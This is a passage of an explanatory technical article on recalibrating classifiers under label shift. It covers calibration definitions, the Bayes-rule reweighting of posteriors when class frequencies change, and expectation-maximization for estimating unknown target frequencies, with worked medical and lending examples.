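# Recalibrating a classifier when class frequencies change (label shift)

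## What is label shift, and what is a calibrated probability?

Label shift is a change in how common each class is between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on, while the cases within each class look the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) gives the usual medical example of a classifier that estimates from a patient's symptoms whether they have a certain disease. The classifier works reliably in the clinic until an outbreak begins. The disease still produces the same symptoms, but many more people have it, so a patient with those symptoms is now more likely to be ill than the classifier's output suggests.

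Suppose the only symptom is a cough, which 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have. In a population of 10,000 where 1% are ill, 80 ill people and 990 healthy people cough, so a person with a cough is ill with probability 80/1,070, or 7.5%. In the outbreak, 10% are ill, so 800 ill people and 900 healthy people cough. The probability rises to 800/1,700, or 47%, but a classifier fitted before the outbreak still outputs 7.5%.

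The source is the distribution that supplied the labelled data, here the population before the outbreak. The target is the distribution in which the classifier is used, and only unlabelled cases are available from it. The features of a case are written x, its class y, source probabilities p and target probabilities q. The class frequency, or prior, is the share of all cases that belong to a class. In the example, p(ill) is 1% and q(ill) is 10%. The posterior is the probability of a class given the features, written p(y|x) in the source and q(y|x) in the target. The 7.5% and 47% above are posteriors. The class weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) is the factor by which a class's frequency changes from source to target. It is 10 for the ill and about 0.91 for the healthy.

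Any target distribution can be split into two factors, q(x,y) = q(y)q(x|y). Label shift is the assumption that the second factor has not changed, so that q(x|y) = p(x|y) and therefore

q(x,y) = q(y)p(x|y).

All the change then comes from q(y). With k classes, q(y) is k numbers that add up to one, however many pixels or symptoms x contains, so it may be possible to recover it without labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) adds the condition that every class present in the target must also occur in the source. Otherwise, a class weight would have zero in its denominator, and the labelled data would contain no examples of the new class. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift".

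### When label shift is plausible

Label shift is plausible when the class causes the features. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction, and uses handwritten digit recognition as an example. The digit a person intends to write is the class, and it drives the hand movement that produces the image. The paper assumes that the mechanism turning cause into effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If people start writing more 7s, there is no reason for the shape of a 7 to change. The posterior p(y|x) can change, because it depends on both the mechanism and the class frequencies.

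Diagnosis fits the same pattern as long as the features are symptoms or scans. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) draw this pattern as a chain in which the population affects the class and the class affects the features. They contrast it with a chain in which the population affects the features and the features affect the outcome, which is common when a model forecasts a later event. For example, blood pressure and smoking help cause heart attacks. If a clinic's patients start smoking more, heart attacks will become more frequent there, but that is no reason to think future heart-attack patients will have the same features as past ones.

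The independence assumption can fail even when the causal direction is right. For example, a clinic that tests more widely during an outbreak will find milder cases, which changes the average symptoms of its ill patients. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) ask users to verify that the disease causes the appearance of the image before they apply a correction. They exclude changes in how the disease appears or how the images are acquired from their analysis.

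The other reason is sampling, which can produce label shift by design. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people with and without a disease in proportions they choose, which is often the only practical way to study a rare disease. If they sample at random within each group, the features in each group match those in the population and only the class frequencies are wrong. *Comparison of Bayesian approaches for developing prediction models in rare disease* warns that risks estimated from such data are too high for the general population. The usual regression model still correctly estimates how strongly each feature is associated with the disease. But as *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains, its probabilities no longer estimate a person's chance of having the disease unless researchers get the true prevalence from another source, typically the literature.

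In machine learning, image collections often hold equal numbers of each class, as Lipton and colleagues note, although real classes are rarely equally common. Practitioners with a rare class also balance their data on purpose, by discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones or generating synthetic rare ones. The best-known method for generating them is SMOTE, which places new points between existing rare cases. The survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) counts 3,097 publications that propose a method of this kind. In all these situations, the balanced training set is the source and the population, with its true class frequencies, is the target. Randomly discarding or duplicating cases preserves the distribution of features within each class, apart from sampling noise. Interpolating between cases, as SMOTE does, preserves it only approximately.

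Label shift differs from two other kinds of change. In covariate shift, the distribution of features changes but the probability of each class given the features stays the same, as when a clinic starts to see older patients whose risk at each age is the same as before. In concept shift, the probability of a class given the features changes in a way that a change in class frequencies alone does not explain, as when a new strain of a virus causes different symptoms.

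### What calibration means

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains on about 80% of those days. No single day can prove the forecast wrong, so checking calibration requires many forecasts. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an early check, a 1920 table that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low.

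Calibration differs from accuracy. In the population before the outbreak, a classifier that assigns everyone a 1% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) shows that a problem typically has infinitely many calibrated classifiers, from this uninformative one to the ideal one that outputs the true posterior for every case.

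With two classes there is only one number to check. With three or more the output is a list of probabilities, one per class, and calibration comes in different strengths:

- Calibration of the top prediction, often called confidence calibration, looks only at the class with the highest probability. Among all cases where that probability is 0.6, the predicted class is right 60% of the time.
- Calibration class by class, or classwise calibration, looks at each class separately. Among all cases given a 0.3 probability of class 2, 30% belong to class 2, and the same goes for every class and every value.
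- Canonical calibration looks at the whole list. Among all cases given the probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the three classes occur in exactly those proportions.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example that distinguishes canonical calibration from the other two. A three-class classifier outputs the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in each of their six possible orders equally often. The highest probability is always 0.6, and the predicted class is right 60% of the time on average.

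The errors also cancel when we look at each class separately, even though none of the six lists is correct as a whole. Two of the lists give class 1 a probability of 0.1. When the classifier outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the true proportions of the classes are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). When it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), they are (0, 0.7, 0.3). The share of class 1 is 0.2 in one case and 0 in the other, which averages to the predicted 0.1. The averages also match the predictions for every other class and value.

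Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) show in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that canonical calibration implies the other two kinds, but neither of those implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, a classifier always outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the true proportions are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Its top prediction is calibrated, but its other two probabilities are each off by 0.2. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example of the reverse, a set of 40 cases on which a classifier is calibrated class by class, but its 20 predictions made with confidence 0.4 are right only 35% of the time.

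The names vary between papers. Canonical calibration is also called auto-calibration, multiclass calibration and calibration in the strong sense, while Guo and colleagues, in an influential 2017 paper on neural networks, used "perfect calibration" for the top-prediction kind. A claim that a classifier "is calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the writer is using.

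Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine two outputs for a self-driving car's camera: 0.9 for "no creature" with 0.1 for "person", and 0.9 for "no creature" with 0.1 for "animal". A check of only the top prediction would not distinguish them, but if people on the road became much more common, the first output would need a large correction and the second hardly any. Canonical calibration, the strongest property, is also the hardest to check, because few cases share the same complete list of probabilities. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) calls it infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, and most evaluations test a weaker property.

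Experiments often use two measures of calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by their top probability, then averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of cases. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) describes a class-wise version, which computes the error for each class and averages over the classes.

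Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, averaged over cases. Its expected value is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probabilities, so it penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. ECE does not penalise uninformative predictions, so a classifier that outputs the class frequencies for every case can have an ECE of zero.

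### Why a change of frequencies breaks calibration

Each of these definitions compares the classifier's outputs with how often the classes occur among the cases it receives. Calibration therefore holds relative to a particular distribution, as Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*. The cough classifier was perfectly calibrated at 7.5% before the outbreak. During the outbreak it computes the same function of the same symptom, but 47% of the people to whom it gives 7.5% are ill.

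Godau and colleagues measured the effect on 30 medical image classification tasks. They trained one neural network per task and drew test sets in which the largest class was between 1 and 10 times the size of the smallest. The networks stayed the same, but their class-wise calibration error generally grew as the test frequencies moved away from balance. The researchers created the shift by subsampling, so the experiment isolates the effect of class frequencies well but does not measure how large the shifts between real hospitals are. They also looked at 53 publications that had used the same data between 2020 and early 2023 and found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

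*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examines how artificially balancing the training data affects models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The training set had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign cases, a ratio of 1:4.2. Models fitted to the original data were close to calibrated on average. Models fitted after balancing, by any of three methods, overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5. This is about what one would expect, since changing the ratio from 1:4.2 to 1:1 multiplies the odds of malignancy by 4.2. The balanced models were no better at ranking patients by risk.

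Real changes are seldom pure label shift. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* evaluated a model that ignored how widespread infection was. The model's average predicted risk was almost the same in every period, but the observed risk was ten times higher in the second period than in the first. Models that included estimates of current infection levels kept predicted and observed risks close in all periods. The first model's calibration failed even though the model had not changed, but this was hardly pure label shift, because age and existing illness help cause death from COVID-19 rather than result from it.

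When label shift holds, recalibrating a classifier involves two tasks. The first, called quantification, is to estimate the new class frequencies q(y) from unlabelled target cases. The second is to correct each probability with Bayes' rule, using only the old posterior and the class weights.

Quantification is harder than it looks because the obvious shortcuts depend on the old frequencies. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and then flags 5% of patients in January. They suspect the true rate is even higher, since a classifier fitted under the old frequencies will tend to miss doubtful cases. In the cough example, the true rate during the outbreak is 10%. Counting everyone who coughs as ill gives an estimate of 17%, and averaging the old classifier's probabilities over the whole population gives about 1.5%.

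## How are probabilities corrected when the new class frequencies are known?

If the target frequencies are known, the correction takes one multiplication per class and one division. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), derive it by writing Bayes' rule twice. In the source, the probability of the features x within class y is

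p(x|y) = p(y|x)p(x) / p(y),

and in the target it is

q(x|y) = q(y|x)q(x) / q(y).

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides are equal too. Solving for the target posterior gives

q(y|x) = [p(x)/q(x)] · w(y)p(y|x).

The factor p(x)/q(x) looks like a problem, because x may be an image and nobody knows how probable a particular image is. But the factor is the same for every class, and the target posteriors must add up to one, which determines it. The result is

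q(y|x) = w(y)p(y|x) / Σₖ w(k)p(k|x),

where the sum runs over all classes k. In words, multiply each source posterior by the weight of its class, then divide by the total.

In the cough example, the old posteriors are 0.075 for ill and 0.925 for healthy, and the weights are 10 and 0.91. Multiplying each posterior by its weight gives 0.75 and 0.84, which add up to 1.59. Dividing 0.75 by 1.59 gives a 47% probability of illness, the same result as from the counts. The total, 1.59, is also the ratio q(x)/p(x), which compares how common coughing is in the outbreak (17%) with how common it was before (10.7%).

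Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the two-class version as a theorem about changed base rates. The theorem concerns true probabilities, regardless of how a classifier estimates them, so it applies to both neural networks and decision trees, provided their outputs are correct for the source. Elkan finds it remarkable because it lets a classifier trained on one population be used on another, while almost all machine learning research assumes the two are the same.

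A classifier can also be retrained on data resampled to the target frequencies. Elkan discusses such rebalancing as a way to handle some errors being worse than others, and argues that it changes little in what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so rebalancing changes only its estimate of the class frequencies, which the formula can change after training. Elkan therefore recommends training on the data as given and adjusting the decisions afterwards.

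Decision tree pruning is one exception. When all classes but one are rare, the C4.5 algorithm often prunes its tree to a single node, which gives every case the same class probabilities. Reweighting these probabilities only turns the old class frequencies into the new ones and can't recover distinctions that the classifier never learned.

### The same correction as odds and logits

With two classes, dividing one corrected posterior by the other cancels the total:

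q(1|x)/q(0|x) = [w(1)/w(0)] · p(1|x)/p(0|x).

The correction multiplies the odds of every case by the same number. Posterior odds are the prior odds, which are the odds of the class before anything is known about the case, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the features are in one class than in the other. Label shift does not change the likelihood ratio, so only the prior odds need replacing.

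Flores and colleagues write the replacement as two steps. The first removes the source frequencies, which gives the probability the case would have if both classes were equally common. The second multiplies the resulting odds by the target odds, q(1)/q(0). A developer could publish the probability from the first step and leave the second step to each clinic.

Neural networks usually compute a raw score, or logit, for each class and turn the logits z(y) into probabilities with the softmax function, p(y|x) = exp z(y) / Σₖ exp z(k). Multiplying exp z(y) by w(y) is the same as adding log w(y) to z(y), so the correction only adds a constant to each class's logit before the softmax.

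With two classes, the correction adds log w(1) − log w(0) to the log-odds of every case. In logistic regression, this changes only the intercept, so a case-control study can estimate the effects of risk factors correctly and still give the wrong risks.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of shift, but fits the constant to a labelled pilot sample from the target. It chooses the constant that makes the average corrected score equal the share of positive cases in the pilot. If label shift holds and the classifier was calibrated, the fitted constant will match log w(1) − log w(0) apart from sampling noise, because correct target posteriors average to the frequency of positives in the target. If either condition fails, the average corrected score will still match the pilot's share of positives, but the individual probabilities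 may be wrong.

Only the ratios between the weights matter, since multiplying them all by the same number changes nothing after rescaling. The formula leaves a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged for any positive weights, so it cannot correct such outputs from an overconfident classifier.

### A test with two possible scores

Suppose half the people in the source are sick. A test gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and a score of 0.1 to everyone else. In the target, only 20% are sick. The following table counts the cases per 1,000 people.

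| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9, sick | 450 | 180 |
| Score 0.9, healthy | 50 | 80 |
| Share sick at score 0.9 | 90% | 69% |
| Score 0.1, sick | 50 | 20 |
| Score 0.1, healthy | 450 | 720 |
| Share sick at score 0.1 | 10% | 2.7% |

The test is calibrated in the source, since 450 of the 500 people who score 0.9 are sick, as are 50 of the 500 who score 0.1. In the target, both scores are too high.

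The weights are w(sick) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and w(healthy) = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. For the score 0.9, the products are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, so the corrected probability is 0.36/0.52 = 0.69. For the score 0.1, the products are 0.04 and 1.44, so the corrected probability is 0.04/1.48 = 0.027. Both match the fractions from the counts, 180/260 and 20/740.

The correction divides the odds by four each time. Odds of 9 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 36. The probabilities fall by different amounts, 0.21 and 0.07, so subtracting a fixed amount from every probability would not work.

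### Why calibration carries over

The result agrees with the counts because reweighting a canonically calibrated classifier with the true weights always gives a classifier that is canonically calibrated on the target. Let f be the classifier and s one of the lists of probabilities it can output, with s(y) the entry for class y. Calibration on the source means that p(y|f(x)=s) = s(y). The proof has three steps.

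1. The output f(x) depends only on the features. Since the features within each class have the same distribution in source and target, so do the outputs: p(f(x)=s|y) = q(f(x)=s|y). Moreo notes that this holds for any deterministic function of the features.
2. The derivation from Bayes' rule therefore works with "f(x)=s" in place of x. It gives q(y|f(x)=s) = w(y)s(y) / Σₖ w(k)s(k).
3. The right-hand side is the corrected output. So among target cases with the original output s, the classes occur in exactly the corrected proportions. If several original outputs lead to the same corrected output, each of these groups has those proportions, and so does their union.

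The proof does not require f to output the true posterior for each individual. The two-score test gives the same score to people whose risks may differ widely, yet its corrected scores are calibrated. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, use this to correct groups of cases with similar scores. They calculate each class's share of each group in the source data, then reweight the shares.

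They also show that even an ideal classifier, which outputs the true source posterior, needs the correction. In their simulation, the two classes are equally common in the source, but class 1 makes up 80% of the target. If the source probabilities still held, about half of the target cases given a probability of class 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 would belong to class 1, but far more do. The formula changes a probability of 0.5 to 0.8.

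The proof does require the classifier to be calibrated on the source first, and a later section takes up what kind of calibration is enough. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, tested the two steps separately in a simulation with a deliberately miscalibrated classifier. Positive cases made up 50% of the source and 10% of the target, and the researchers had 1,000 labelled source cases and 100 labelled target cases. They measured the mean squared difference between each method's output and the true share of positives among target cases with the same original score:

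| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate on the source, then reweight | 0.0034 |
| Recalibrate on the source only | 0.019 |
| Reweight only | 0.026 |
| Recalibrate from scratch on the 100 target cases | 0.051 |

The combined method used the target labels only to count the classes. Recalibrating from scratch did worst because 100 cases can fill only a few groups of scores, so the method gave the same probability to cases with quite different risks. Label shift held exactly in this simulation, and the labelled target cases would be more useful where that isn't guaranteed.

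### Rankings do not change, but decisions do

With two classes, the correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same positive number, so it never changes which of two people has the higher predicted risk. Measures that depend only on ranking are therefore the same before and after the correction.

The most common of these is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. For the two-score test, this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.18/2 = 0.90. Because AUROC compares one sick person with one healthy person, it doesn't depend on how common each group is, so it is 0.90 in both the source and the target, before and after the correction.

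Flores and colleagues describe AUROC as a measure of how well the classifier would perform if its scores were ideally calibrated, rather than how well it performs with the scores it outputs. A hospital that monitors only AUROC would not notice if a test overstated everyone's risk.

Accuracy can also fail to reveal the problem. If a doctor classifies everyone with a probability above 0.5 as sick, the two-score test is right 90% of the time in both populations, and the correction changes no decisions because the corrected probability of 0.69 is still above 0.5 and that of 0.027 is below it.

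The result is different at other thresholds. Suppose a follow-up test is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 5% chance of being sick, which means treating a missed sick person as 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up. With the original scores, all 1,000 people in the target get the test, including 800 who are healthy. With the corrected scores, only the 260 people with the higher score get it. This group includes 80 healthy people and leaves out 20 sick people. If each needless follow-up counts as 1 and each missed sick person as 19, the total harm falls from 800 to 80 + 20 × 19 = 460.

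The doctor could also keep the original scores and raise the threshold from 5% to 17%. The decisions would be the same, because an original score of 17% corresponds to a corrected probability of 5%. Moving the threshold is enough for automatic decisions, but not for telling a patient their risk.

If the target frequency is uncertain, so is the right threshold. On the original scale, it would be 32% if 10% of the target population were sick, and 11% if 30% were. Flores and colleagues point out that a classifier used with a single threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold, provided its other scores fall on the correct side of it. When the class frequencies could be anywhere in a range, the classifier must be calibrated over the whole corresponding range of scores.

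A classifier whose scores take more values than just 0.1 and 0.9 often gives some scores close to 0.5, and then leaving the scores uncorrected lowers accuracy. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with 500 cases of each of two classes, and tested it on sets in which the first class made up between 10% and 90% of cases. When the first class made up 10%, correcting with the true frequencies raised average accuracy over ten repetitions from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 90%, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.0%. At 40% and 60%, the correction made almost no difference. The most probable class changed for many cases only when the frequencies changed a lot.

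With three or more classes, the correction can even change how cases rank by their probability of belonging to a given class. Suppose the classes make up 40%, 20% and 40% of the source and 40%, 40% and 20% of the target, so the weights are 1, 2 and 0.5. Case A has source posteriors (0.5, 0.5, 0) and case B has (0.4, 0, 0.6). Before the correction, A is more likely than B to belong to class 1. Afterwards, A's probability of class 1 is 0.33 and B's is 0.57, because A's only alternative has become more common and B's has become rarer.

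### Effects on medical image classifiers

Godau and colleagues studied decisions and performance scores as well as calibration in 30 medical image tasks. The more the class frequencies differed between development and deployment, the further a decision rule chosen on the development data was from the best one for the new frequencies, and the less accurately performance measured during development described performance after deployment. AUROC stayed stable.

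The longer journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds experiments on estimating the new frequencies. It finds that the estimates are accurate and that adjusting a trained classifier to them could improve its decisions and make performance estimates more reliable, without newly labelled images from the place where the classifier will be used. The correction would probably help less where hospitals also differ in their scanners and patients.

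### Which frequencies to use

The target frequencies are sometimes available. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a tool that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory cultures are ready. A hospital can enter its own resistance rate, and the tool reweights its predictions accordingly. The rate can come from the hospital's antibiogram, a summary of how often local bacteria resist each drug.

To test this, the developers trained a model on three of four hospital sites, recalibrated it on held-out data from the same three, and applied it to the fourth using that site's resistance rate. They removed local prevalence from the model's inputs because the output of a model that uses it is already partly adjusted, and reweighting that output would count the same information twice.

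The developers state that the tool assumes label shift between hospitals. This assumption is debatable for antibiotic resistance, because earlier antibiotic use helps cause it. If some hospitals prescribe antibiotics more freely than others, the characteristics of their resistant patients may differ, as well as their resistance rates.

The correction also needs the source class frequencies, p(y), which must come from the data on which the outputs are calibrated. If a developer trains on artificially balanced classes and then recalibrates on a sample with natural frequencies, p(y) is the class frequency in the recalibration sample. Using the balanced frequencies would correct a second time for the difference between the balanced and natural frequencies.

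A zero-shot model has no source class frequencies because it wasn't trained on examples of the task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) averages such a model's predictions over a set of development examples and uses the result as an "implicit prior" in place of p(y).

An error in the target frequencies carries over to the corrected probabilities. If a clinic believes that 10% of its patients are sick when the true figure is 20%, it will correct a score of 0.9 to 0.5 instead of 0.69. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that, for a classifier calibrated on the source, the error in the probabilities, summed over the classes, is at most twice the largest error in any weight, divided by the smallest nonzero true weight. For the clinic this bound is 2 × 0.2/0.4 = 1, while the actual error is 0.38, so the bound is loose. It still shows that the risk of large errors is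 greatest when some class has become much rarer than in the source, because the smallest weight is then close to zero.

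## How does expectation-maximization find class frequencies that are unknown?

Even without labels, the target cases contain information about how common each class is. In the two-score test, 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people score 0.9. If 260 of 1,000 new patients score 0.9, the share a of sick people must satisfy 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.26, so a is 0.20. This is easy because the test has only two scores, but a neural network gives almost every case a different list of probabilities, and no class frequencies will match all of them exactly. Saerens and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximization (EM) to look for the frequencies that make the observed cases most probable.

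### The likelihood of unlabelled cases

The likelihood of a set of class frequencies is the probability of the observed data if those frequencies are correct. A target case with features x can come from any class, so under label shift its probability is the sum of q(k)p(x|k) over all classes k. For independent cases x₁, x₂ and so on, the likelihood is the product

L(q) = Πᵢ Σₖ q(k)p(xᵢ|k).

This seems to require p(x|k), a model of everything that cases of each class can look like, which is very hard to build for images. Bayes' rule makes it unnecessary. Substituting p(k|x)p(x)/p(k) for p(x|k) and taking logarithms gives

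log L(q) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ) + Σᵢ log Σₖ w(k)p(k|xᵢ).

The first sum does not depend on q, so it does not affect which frequencies are best. The second contains only the classifier's outputs and the class weights. Its inner sum, Σₖ w(k)p(k|xᵢ), is the denominator of the correction formula.

In the two-score test, where half the source is sick, the weights are 2a for the sick and 2(1 − a) for the healthy. The total is then 0.2 + 1.6a for a score of 0.9 and 1.8 − 1.6a for a score of 0.1, so the part of the log-likelihood that matters is

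260 log(0.2 + 1.6a) + 740 log(1.8 − 1.6a).

It is highest at a = 0.20, the same answer as before.

*Semi-Supervised Learning of Class Balance under Class-Prior Change by Distribution Matching* (du Plessis and Sugiyama, 2012) shows that maximizing the likelihood is equivalent to mixing the source distributions of the classes until the mixture is as close as possible to the target distribution. Closer here means a lower Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

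### The algorithm

The correction formula needs the target frequencies. Correct target posteriors would reveal those frequencies, because they average to them, but calculating the posteriors requires the formula. EM gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with the source frequencies, q₀(y) = p(y).
2. Correct every posterior as if the current estimate qₜ were true: qₜ(y|xᵢ) = [qₜ(y)/p(y)]p(y|xᵢ) / Σₖ [qₜ(k)/p(k)]p(k|xᵢ).
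3. Average the corrected posteriors over all target cases to get the next estimate, qₜ₊₁(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

EM is a general method for fitting models when some of the data are missing, in this case the class labels. If the labels were known, the most likely frequency of a class would be its share of the cases. EM uses probabilities in place of the labels, so a patient with a corrected probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a sick person and 0.3 of a healthy one. Each round increases the likelihood until the estimate settles. At that point, the average of the corrected posteriors equals the class frequencies used to correct them.

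The following table works through the two-score test, with 260 scores of 0.9 and 740 scores of 0.1.

| Round | Estimate used | Corrected score of 0.9 | Corrected score of 0.1 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.800 | 0.047 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.243 | 0.743 | 0.034 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.716 | 0.030 | 0.208 |
| Limit | 0.200 | 0.692 | 0.027 | 0.200 |

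From here on, each round removes slightly more than half of the remaining error, and after ten rounds the estimate is 0.2001. The corrected probabilities in the last row are the same as those in the previous section, so EM gives both the new frequencies and the corrected outputs. EM never uses the features, so a round takes no longer for large images than for a short list of symptoms.

The source frequencies p(y) usually come from counting labels. Alexandari and colleagues instead average the classifier's calibrated probabilities over held-out source cases. If the calibration is imperfect, the two values can differ, and EM started from the counted labels will then estimate a shift even when nothing has changed. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, given enough data and no shift, EM returns the original frequencies only if p(y) is the average prediction.

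### Why one round is not enough

In the first round the estimate equals the source frequencies, so the correction changes nothing, and the result is simply the average of the old posteriors. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, calculates how far this average moves when there are two classes:

average = (1 − R²)p(1) + R²q(1).

R² is the variance of the source posteriors divided by p(1)(1 − p(1)). It is 0 for a classifier that gives everyone the same probability and 1 for one that always identifies the class with certainty. For the two-score test it is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so the first round moves the estimate 64% of the way from 0.50 to 0.20. For the cough classifier it is about 0.05, which is why averaging its probabilities gave 1.5% when 10% of people were ill.

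Tasche applies this to an invented mortgage portfolio, in which lenders predict losses from the size of each loan relative to the property's value. Last year they lost about 2.5% of the money lent. This year, loans larger than the property's value make up 13.3% of the portfolio, up from 10.3%. Averaging last year's loss rates over the new mix of loans gives a forecast of 2.8%, while maximum likelihood gives 7.1%. The gap is large because relative loan size predicts losses poorly, with an R² of 7.7%. The lower forecast would be right under covariate shift, where each kind of loan keeps its old loss rate. Covariate shift and label shift both fit the new mix of loans exactly, so the mix can't be used to choose between the forecasts.

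EM's estimate also depends on averaging probabilities instead of counting decisions. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) examines a similar method, CDE-Iterate, which in every round counts the cases the adjusted classifier assigns to each class. In the two-score test, it would count the 260 people with the higher score as sick and estimate 26%. At that frequency, their corrected probability of being sick is 0.76, so the next round would count the same people and the estimate would stay at 26%.

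Tasche shows that CDE-Iterate can give the wrong frequency even with unlimited data, while EM with correct source posteriors recovers the true frequencies of two classes exactly. The proof assumes slightly less than label shift, because it allows the distribution of features within each class to change as long as the ratio between the two classes' distributions stays the same at every x.

### Why there are no local maxima to get stuck in

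Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum, a set of frequencies that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They had not seen this happen, but EM in general guarantees no more than a local maximum. In this case the worry was unnecessary, as du Plessis and Sugiyama pointed out ten years later. Alexandari and colleagues give a short proof, which starts from the log-likelihood without its constant term:

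Σᵢ log Σₖ [p(k|xᵢ)/p(k)]q(k).

The fractions in square brackets depend only on the classifier and the source, so they are fixed, and the inner sum is a linear function of the unknown frequencies. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, meaning its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so the log-likelihood is concave. The allowed frequencies are non-negative and add up to one, and every point on a straight line between two allowed sets of frequencies is also allowed. If another set had a higher likelihood, the likelihood would start to rise as soon as one moved straight towards it. A local maximum must therefore be a global one.

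Alexandari and colleagues also show that the log-likelihood has an upper bound as long as every class occurs in the source. EM therefore converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate, as does any standard convex optimization algorithm. With two classes, solving one equation for one unknown is enough.

The algorithm is older than the 2002 paper. Tasche notes that Peters and Coberly studied it in 1976 and gave conditions under which it converges. They wrote it in terms of the densities p(x|y), but the version with posteriors is the practical one for a modern classifier, which outputs p(y|x) directly.

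Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, point out that EM can get stuck, even though the function it maximizes is concave, if its estimate puts every case in the same class. The other classes then have a frequency of zero, and step 2 multiplies their posteriors by zero in every later round, so EM stays at this estimate even though it is not a peak of the likelihood. Starting from positive source frequencies normally avoids this. Saerens and Decaestecker suggest maximizing the concave function directly with a more stable algorithm.

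EM can also have difficulty when a class is very rare. Even if nobody in the target were sick, about 100 of 1,000 people would score 0.9 on the two-score test. If only 80 do, the likelihood is highest when the frequency of sickness is zero. Tasche warns that EM can approach zero so slowly that it is unclear whether a class is absent or just very rare. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the likelihood, can be faster but may become unstable near zero.

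*Beyond Invariance* (2022) treats each combination of a class and another attribute as its own class, so it has many frequencies to estimate. To make the estimates for rare classes more stable, it adds pseudo-counts, which act like a few imaginary cases of each class, before dividing by the total in step 3. The problem remains concave, but the imaginary cases move the estimate towards the frequencies the researchers chose for them.

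### When the best estimate is unique

The log-likelihood is concave, but it can have a flat top, where many sets of class frequencies fit the data equally well. Suppose a doctor records only whether patients cough, and 80% of people with flu, 45% of people with a cold and 10% of healthy people cough. If 45% of the target patients cough, they might all have colds, or half might have flu and half might be healthy. More data of this kind could never distinguish these two cases, and the result of EM would depend on the frequencies it started from.

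*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions that together rule this out. The classifier must be canonically calibrated on the source, and the distributions of its outputs within each class must be linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a linear combination of the others'. The example fails the second condition because the distribution for colds is halfway between those for flu and for health. If both conditions hold, the true weights are the only maximum of the expected log-likelihood, and the estimate from a sample converges to them as the number of target cases grows.

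With two classes, the outputs only need to be distributed differently in one class than in the other, so even a poor classifier can suffice. With more classes, one can compute the average probability the classifier gives to each class among source cases of each true class, and check whether the matrix of these averages is invertible. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated classifier, this matrix is invertible exactly when the classes' output distributions are linearly independent. Black-box shift estimation, the subject of the next section, also needs an invertible matrix.

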